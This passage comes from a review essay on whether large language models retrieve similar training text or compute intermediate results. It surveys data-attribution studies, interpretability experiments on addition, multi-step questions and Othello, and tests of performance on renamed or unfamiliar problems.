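These findings depend on influence functions, which may be unreliable. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether training had converged and, more fundamentally, that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the measured effects of removing or reweighting training examples. Ruis and colleagues found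 that removing the most influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones, but their main results concern pretraining.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by pretraining a second model without certain sentences. They removed every sentence they could find that had a particular property and confirmed that the second model lacked the corresponding ability. Then they checked whether influence functions, applied to the original model, identified the removed sentences. The models were small, with the GPT-2 architecture and at most 5.6 billion tokens of training text.

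How well this worked depended on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences had the right grammatical property. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent did, though many of the others were still relevant, like "the boy hurt his knee". Simple word matching found the right sentences for reflexives every time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that word matching does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

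Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the most influential sentences for a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned both Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. This complicates Ruis and colleagues' contrast, because a factual answer can depend on many sentences that don't state the fact.

The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which its training text offered reasonable support. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each known fact, along with those that mentioned only one part if that part was fairly rare, and retrained the model. It lost 261 of the facts, or about 40 per cent, and still chose the right answer for the rest. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since the test was multiple choice and the model could favour common answers. The filter may also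 have missed sentences that used other names. Even so, a search for the sentence that states a fact cannot explain a right answer from a model trained without that sentence. By contrast, when they removed sentences that used words such as "anymore" in their usual negative settings, accuracy on the grammar rule for those words fell from 86 per cent to 54, where guessing would give 50.

Several newer methods try to avoid the weaknesses of influence functions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of a model towards a given output and another away from it, then looks for the training examples on which the two copies differ most in loss. Its results agreed well with those from models retrained from scratch. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that results from one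 family of methods may be incomplete, and that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim.

All of these methods connect a document to an output without showing what the model does in between. A page about slopes might help a model calculate, or it might only help it write in the style of a worked solution, and the influence score could be the same in both cases. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) partly addresses this by tracing training text to particular components inside a model, such as induction heads, and then changing the text to see whether those components form differently.

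## Evidence that models compute intermediate results

Some researchers look for intermediate results inside the model, because tracing a document's influence doesn't show what the model does between the prompt and the answer. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then under the procedure account the model should first work out "Texas", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Under the retrieval account, the model could skip that step by matching the question to text that mentions Dallas and Austin together.

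Researchers often look for an intermediate result, such as "Texas", in the hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from them. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also change the quantity and check whether the output changes to match. The change has to be specific, because any serious damage to a model will alter its answers, but only replacing Texas with California should produce "Sacramento".

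### States and rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because they usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features. Each feature is inactive most of the time and often responds to one recognisable concept. For each prompt, the researchers graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others. The graph describes the substitute, not Claude itself, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

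For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas. Together with features for naming a capital, the Texas features made "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that was not a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

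A search for text similar to the prompt would not produce "Sacramento", because the prompt still named Dallas. But the graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, which may reflect a memorised association. Both this shortcut and the two-step route contributed to the answer. Each step of the longer route could also be a look-up, as it would be under the two-level view.

The same study looked at rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, whereas a model that writes one token at a time might be expected to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break led the model to end the second line with "habit", while the same change at other positions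 had no effect. The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison.

Later positions can attend to the line break, so training favours a hidden state there that makes the next line easier to predict.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model had no plan in the others or whether their substitute model lacked the right features. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" to the model's computation on 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

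### Words the model does not write

Lindsey and colleagues mostly report examples in which their method worked, so their study can't show how often a model answers in two steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whole sets of prompts on newer Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the hidden states for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the hidden state in that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, either immediately or later. They calculate the directions from the matrix

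J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

which measures how a small change in the hidden state at one layer affects the final hidden states at that position and later ones. They average over positions and over 1,000 prompts, so that the direction reflects a general readiness to write the token and not its role in one sentence. Combining J with the matrix that produces the logits gives one vector per token.

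For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the hidden states and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and replacements drawn at random from the same category. The answer changed to the predicted one in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

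The swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step if the "ant" vector already contained a little of the answer "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

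They also tested whether different operations read the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" in the hidden states made the model give the correct capital, language and continent for China. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens, and number words did worst. A search for text similar to the whole prompt seems unlikely to explain the successes, because one fixed change to the hidden states changed the answers to several different questions. The many failures could mean either that the model uses other representations or that the lens measures these ones badly.

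Ordinary continuation did not depend on these representations. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, so its presence alone would not have shown which task depended on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the two kinds of processing to planning where to go shopping and adjusting one's posture.

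Work that bypasses the lens is not necessarily similarity search, although this result could give some support to the retrieval account, which describes fluent continuation better than it describes other behaviour. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of the line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did so, and changing the lens directions for numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length, the numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The model evidently had the length available in some other form while it was breaking the lines.

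### One sum in detail

Arithmetic is useful here because anyone can work out what the intermediate quantities ought to be. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models got between 77 and 98 per cent of the sums right. In their hidden states, each number has a position on a line and a position on each of four circles. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 36 and 96 occupy the same point. The hidden state for a number a is roughly a fitted matrix times the list

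[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. They propose that the models add by turning the circles like clock hands, so that the angles for the two numbers add up to the angle for the answer. For 36 + 59 this works as follows:

| Period of the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the answer |
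|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The circle with period 100 would almost be enough to identify a number if the model could read angles exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The numbers 95 and 195 share a point on all four circles, so only their positions on the line distinguish them.

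To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on sums with the wrong first number and replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the complete hidden state. The helix, which is described by nine quantities, therefore recovered about 86 per cent of the effect. It recovered a larger share for subtracting 23 (7.05 out of 7.45) but a smaller share on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 out of 7.86).

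Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the main stages of the addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. How the middle layers combine the angles remains unknown. The researchers suspect that these layers use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not isolate that calculation.

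*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined individual feed-forward neurons in several of the same models and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers, rather than a general algorithm. When Llama 3 8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose a second rule favours results that end in 8 and a third favours results between 140 and 165. The model then answers 158 because it is the only number that fits all three rules, although no single rule identifies it.

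The parts of the model that the researchers identified accounted for 96 per cent of its performance on basic arithmetic, as measured by the logit of the right answer on problems it had solved. Within those parts, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers accounted for most of this performance, and 91 per cent of these neurons matched a rule that the researchers could name. Silencing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems.

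*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the work on Dallas and rabbits, reports evidence that fits both descriptions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum as about 92. Another set handled the last digits, and included a look-up feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 and favours numbers ending in 5. Together, the two sets favoured 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers can therefore use their account of the circuit to predict which part of the answer will change, but not always what it will change to.

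There is a mathematical reason for the look-up features. Suppose a single feature had to respond to every sum equal to 5. Its input is a contribution u from the first number plus a contribution v from the second, and it responds when the total is above zero. If it responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0

so it must also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, which are the wrong sums. The model needs an intermediate step, just as Malach's linear predictor needed an extra token to compute exclusive-or.

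Ameisen and colleagues think their features show more and less precise versions of the clock method. But some features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and the circles cannot describe this pattern. The clock is probably a good account of how these models represent numbers, but it probably doesn't fully explain what they do with them.

The look-up feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next token was the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration to a starting time. These passages have almost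 nothing in common except the addition, so the reuse is better evidence for a learned procedure than correct sums in the usual format. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school, and did not mention the look-up method.

### The Othello board

Much of the interest in internal models of a subject began with *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The transformer received only the names of the squares, not the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. It still did so when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible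 first moves from its training data and tested it on those games.

The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the hidden states. Linear probes did badly, but probes with one non-linear layer were right about 98 per cent of the time. They then adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output showed that a particular disc had changed colour. The transformer's predictions mostly shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that could not arise in a real game, where searching past games would be little help.

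A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed why the linear probes had failed. The transformer represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which makes sense for a system that predicts both players' moves. Working out whether a disc is black means combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is, a form of exclusive-or that a linear probe cannot compute. Linear probes trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" worked very well, and simple additions to the hidden states were enough to change the model's representation of the board.

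Nikankin and colleagues cite a later analysis, from 2024, which found that the Othello transformer also relies on many separate heuristics. They note that a set of heuristics could reliably predict legal moves on a board of fixed size, whereas no heuristic is likely to cover all of arithmetic. The original experiment still shows that the transformer computes the state of the board and uses it, but not that it has a compact version of the rules. Othello is also much easier to model than the world that web text describes.

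### Accurate predictions from incoherent maps

In the 2024 paper *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can predict very well without a consistent picture of its subject. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and could give valid directions between two points. A probe could usually recover the taxi's current location from the hidden states, so by standard measures the models appeared to have learned the map.

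The researchers then applied a stricter test, based on a theorem about simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. A model with a coherent map should accept the same set of onward directions after two routes that end at the same junction, and a different set after two routes that end at different junctions. The models often failed both requirements. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers contained streets that do not exist, some of which crossed over others in physically impossible ways.

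Because of these errors, a model often failed to reach its destination when the researchers forced it to take a detour. Forcing detours at about 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds. A model trained on random journeys instead of efficient ones did considerably better, presumably because random journeys include more of the unusual ways to reach a junction. The quality of the implied map thus depended on the training text as well as the architecture.

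*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a second study led by Vafa, tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits had learned the law that governs them. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas the researchers recovered looked nothing like Newton's law, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

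This is the best evidence so far against the third step of the argument from prediction, which holds that working out the facts is the only practical way to predict them. A planet that orbits a single star follows an ellipse, and anyone who has seen enough of the ellipse can extend it without knowing about forces. Training the transformer to predict positions therefore did little to make it learn Newton's law. Sutskever's claim that good prediction means understanding the reality behind a token holds only where no such shortcut exists.

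However, Vafa's results do not support the retrieval account. The taxi model gives valid directions for journeys missing from its training text, so it is not simply reproducing stored journeys, and retrieval from real streets would not easily explain an impossible one. The results are consistent with a model that has many local rules that agree most of the time. They also come from small transformers trained on a single kind of data. A large assistant's training text contains Newton's law in thousands of places, so whether the assistant applies the law in its own predictions is a separate question.

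### When a collection of rules becomes a procedure

A defender of the retrieval account can reply that a bag of heuristics is itself a form of pattern matching. The description in Nikankin and colleagues supports this reply. Following Geva and colleagues, they treat each neuron as an entry in a key-value memory, with a numerical pattern as the key and likely answers as the value. They describe each rule as memorised and place the whole mechanism between memorisation and a robust algorithm.

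The reply is fair, but it changes what the model is supposed to be matching. A system has to do some arithmetic to tell that the result of "226 − 68 =" lies between 150 and 180, because that range is not a property of the text itself. If "pattern" includes facts like this, long multiplication is also pattern matching. Claude 3.5 Haiku does look up ones digits in a table, but the table holds for numbers of any size.

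A general procedure keeps working on cases that resemble none of the examples it was learned from. One could test whether a model has such a procedure by training it on ordinary text and arithmetic but leaving out every calculation whose answer lies between 150 and 180. A model that depends on a rule for that range could not have learned it and should do noticeably worse there than on either side, while a model with a general method should do about equally well. None of the studies of addition ran this test, which would require training a new model.

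The test would have to leave out the patterns that the rules use. Removing a quarter of all Othello openings did not do that, because the same short lines of discs occur after every opening, so a rule about those lines would work equally well in the removed games.

Testing a model on numbers longer than any in training could help show whether it adds digits and carries or uses a collection of rules about particular ranges, because only the first method should extend to such numbers. In the addition studies, each number was a single token, so the models could learn separate facts about each one. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

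Disabling parts of a model could also help distinguish a general procedure from a bag of heuristics. In a general procedure, every sum passes through the same few steps, so disabling one step should harm all sums that need it. In a bag of heuristics, disabling one rule should mainly harm the problems it covers, and other rules should partly make up for the loss. Nikankin and colleagues saw the second pattern. Their models' errors also fit it, because Llama 3 8B had enough applicable rules for the problems it got wrong, but those rules together added less to the logit of the right answer.

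The evidence on addition favours a mixed account. These models compute intermediate quantities and reuse some of them in very different settings, but they combine them by a kind of weighted vote that can fail. Similarity to existing text doesn't explain this well on its own, and neither does a procedure as reliable as a calculator's.

### How much the methods leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. These prompts may also be unrepresentative, since they may be the ones on which the model happens to work in ways that people can follow.

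The substitute model also differs from the original. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest version for a small 18-layer model chose the same most likely token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was demanding because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute's reconstruction error was about 22 per cent. When they study a single prompt, they add the missing part back as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and copy the original model's attention weights. This guarantees the original's output for that prompt, as Golden's matrices do, so the evidence has to come from the interventions. Because their graphs borrow these parts from the original, they would fail the no-borrowing test as a full description of the model.

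A different limitation is that the lens used by Gurnee and colleagues never captures more than 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden states, though the part it captures seems to matter far more than its size suggests. In a test with 90 two-step questions, they located each intermediate concept by a separate method and split its representation into the part inside the lens directions and the much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. But the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and little is known about what most of the remaining variation does.

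Explaining a model's preferred answer may also be much easier than explaining its full next-token distribution. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the smallest part of each of several models that could approximate the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the most probable tokens. A circuit that accounts for "Austin" could therefore leave the probabilities of other tokens largely unexplained.

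The largest known omission from the graphs is attention. They show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended to the position it came from. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". An induction head explains why the model predicts "Sally" next, but their graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter beside 1945 but didn't show how the model had picked 1945.

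## Performance on problems unlike the training text

The retrieval account predicts that a model will do worse on problems unlike its training text. A fair test needs pairs of problems that are equally hard but differ in familiarity, because unfamiliar problems are often harder for other reasons too. Most results supporting the prediction date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models have narrowed many of the performance gaps.

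### Common and rare versions of one task

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". A shift of 12 is no harder to decode, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text, according to *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 did well on the common shift and poorly on the rare one. It could also apply the function (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but struggled with a similar function that has no special use.

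GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was as a sentence. It decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was probable and 13 per cent when it was improbable. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent if it was not. A program that worked through the letters or words one by one would not be affected by the answer's probability.

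These errors look like retrieval, but a noisy procedure would make them too. McCoy and colleagues derive their predictions from a Bayesian analysis, which says that

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model's decoding favours the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times more common. The model will then favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. If more careful decoding raises the first ratio to 1,000 to 1, the model will favour the right word by 10 to 1. On this view, better reasoning should shrink the effect of probability without removing it.

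McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, behaved in this way. It decoded between 47 and 92 per cent of messages, depending on how probable the answer was. It did much better than older models on rare tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, where it scored 99.9 per cent, but it used far more tokens on this task than on ordinary acronyms. When sorting was made harder by starting every word with the same letter, o1 was also better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

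McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for language models, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming models cannot handle them. Their results show that familiarity affects accuracy, which is a weaker claim than saying that models only perform similarity search.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made a similar case with school arithmetic. They turned questions from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. All the models did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent, though o1-preview lost less, about 17 percentage points. School problems rarely contain unneeded numbers, so a model that has learned to use every number will get these questions wrong, whether it learned this as a pattern of text or as a step in a method.

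### Planning problems with new names

Kambhampati's renaming test better separates a problem's familiarity from its difficulty, because changing the names leaves the logic unchanged. His group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes block-stacking problems in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions, objects and relations.

In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave 600 small problems to a range of models (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*). The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent with the usual names, but no ordinary model reached 5 per cent with misleading names. The researchers then told GPT-4 how to translate the misleading names back into the usual ones, and its score rose only to 10 per cent. This is strong evidence for Kambhampati's view of those models. GPT-4 could solve about a third of the problems with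 the usual names, and language models are generally good at translating between equivalent descriptions, but it could rarely translate a problem and then solve it.

The early version of o1 solved 97.8 per cent of the original problems and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones. In case its training text had included the renamed problems, the researchers made a new set with random strings, and the model solved 37.3 per cent of those. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a later paper on o1, reports a similar gap in a second kind of planning problem, where o1 solved 94 per cent under the usual names and 52 per cent after renaming. o1 also had difficulty with longer problems, solving only 23.6 per cent of 110 block-stacking problems that needed at least 20 steps, even with the usual names. When a goal was impossible, o1 identified it as impossible in only 27 per cent of cases, and in 54 per cent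 it produced a complete plan that could not work.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that earlier models were roughly "approximate retrievers" and that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner", so they treated the renaming test as one a model could begin to pass.

Newer models have come much closer to passing it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains taken from a planning competition. Some had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems solved:

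| System | Usual names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0 |

A defender of the retrieval account can reply that the model recognises familiar problems despite the disguise. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure (for example, it recognised a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid as Sokoban) but never identified the other four.

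Renaming reduced the number of problems the model solved from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not, which is a slightly smaller share. If recognising a familiar puzzle explained the model's success, renaming should have hurt it less in the domains it recognised. Recognition therefore does not seem to account for much, though the comparison is rough because the domains differ in difficulty and written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model has worked out.

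Gemini 3.1 Pro did, however, use many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Renaming does not affect the conventional planners, which typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core.

Planning also seems to involve at least two abilities that do not improve together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 questions about planning to open models with at most 27 billion weights. They found that the results fitted best when the chance of a right answer was the product of two separate chances:

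P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is a model's ability, each b is a question's difficulty, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. The first ability covers single steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what it changes. The second covers the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any series of actions could reach a given state. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. The two probabilities are multiplied, so if the first rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second stays at 0.2, the overall probability rises only from 0.10 to 0.18.

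Models may have learned to carry out individual steps but not to search through many possibilities. That seems to explain this split better than distance from the training text does, because both kinds of question concern the same puzzles in the same vocabulary. But questions of the second kind might also be rarer in training text, and nobody has counted them.

### Towers, boats and the limits of a puzzle

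*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that Marcus cited against reasoning models, used four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Comparing two of the puzzles bears most directly on retrieval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are scarce on the web.

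Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. One decisive objection is that the Apple team counted the models' failures on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution with a boat that holds three.

His other objections are less convincing. He argues that long answers exceed the models' output limits. But by his estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight discs need about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. He acknowledges that the failures begin well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. He also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This is what we would expect under the retrieval account, since such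 programs are common on the web.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the answer is too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight discs, so the length of the answer cannot be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs onwards and often moving discs back and forth without end.

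The River Crossing results were quite different once the impossible puzzles were removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. The structure of the puzzle explains this pattern, and scarcity does not, since written-out solutions for 100 pairs must be rarer on the web than solutions for five. With four seats, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two moves can repeat until everyone is over. This short rule solves the puzzle for 100 pairs in 197 crossings. With three seats there is no such simple rule, so the solver has to search.

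The Tower of Hanoi also has a short rule, but the models did not keep applying it for long enough. Marcus is right to warn that success with four discs can mislead a tester into thinking a model has a general solution. Bubeck claims that OpenAI's models since GPT-5.5 no longer fail in this way. If so, the Apple results would be mainly of historical interest, but this is OpenAI's account of its own models.

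### Languages drawn at random

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) draws its problems at random to avoid familiar puzzles. Each problem uses an artificial language with three letters. A machine with three internal states reads a string one letter at a time and decides whether the string so far belongs to the language.

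In one task, a digit after each letter shows the machine's decision, and the model has to supply the last digit. Suppose a string belongs to the language if it contains an even number of a's. The prompt might then be

a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

The answer is 1, because there are six a's. A 4-gram model, which looks only at the last three symbols, also gets this right. It finds "a0a" earlier in the prompt, sees that 1 came next, and copies it. In the other task, the model sees 30 strings that belong to the language and has to complete a new one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

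| Method | Completing a string | Supplying the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, given only the examples | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| 4-gram counts from the prompt | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 6-gram counts from the prompt | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5, told how the language works | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| Trying every possible machine | 100.0 | 96.4 |

None of the about 25 language models beat the 4-gram counts when given only the examples. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models have learned particular languages but not "a general theory of language". The result fits the prediction that models do badly on unfamiliar problems. But counting n-grams is itself a way to search the prompt for similar text, and the language models did worse than this search. If they only did similarity search, they should have done well on this task, where such a search was nearly enough.

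The second GPT-5 row suggests instead that GPT-5 could do the reasoning but had not worked out from the examples what kind of problem it faced. When the prompt described the hidden machine, GPT-5 did as well as an exhaustive search at supplying the last digit. The description helped less with completing strings, where GPT-5's best score stayed below the 4-gram's. The researchers tested GPT-5 on only 30 languages because of the cost, so its scores are uncertain by several points. It was released in August 2025, and later models may do better.

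### What models solved in 2026

By late 2026, the best models had done well on several tests designed to be new. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. ARC Prize, not OpenAI, ran the test.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

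Unlike the problems in both tests, the unit distance problem had no known answer. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's 2026 proof on this problem cannot be a continuation of an existing solution, because there was none, but it may still rely heavily on existing methods. Without the original chain of thought, outsiders can judge the mathematics but not how the model arrived at it.

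These results are strong evidence against the simplest form of the retrieval account, in which a model can solve a problem only if its training text contains something close to the answer. They do not show that models do as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones, because a single high score gives no comparison with an equally difficult familiar problem. The renaming tests allow that comparison, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on the renamed problems.

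### Leaked answers, familiar methods and outside help

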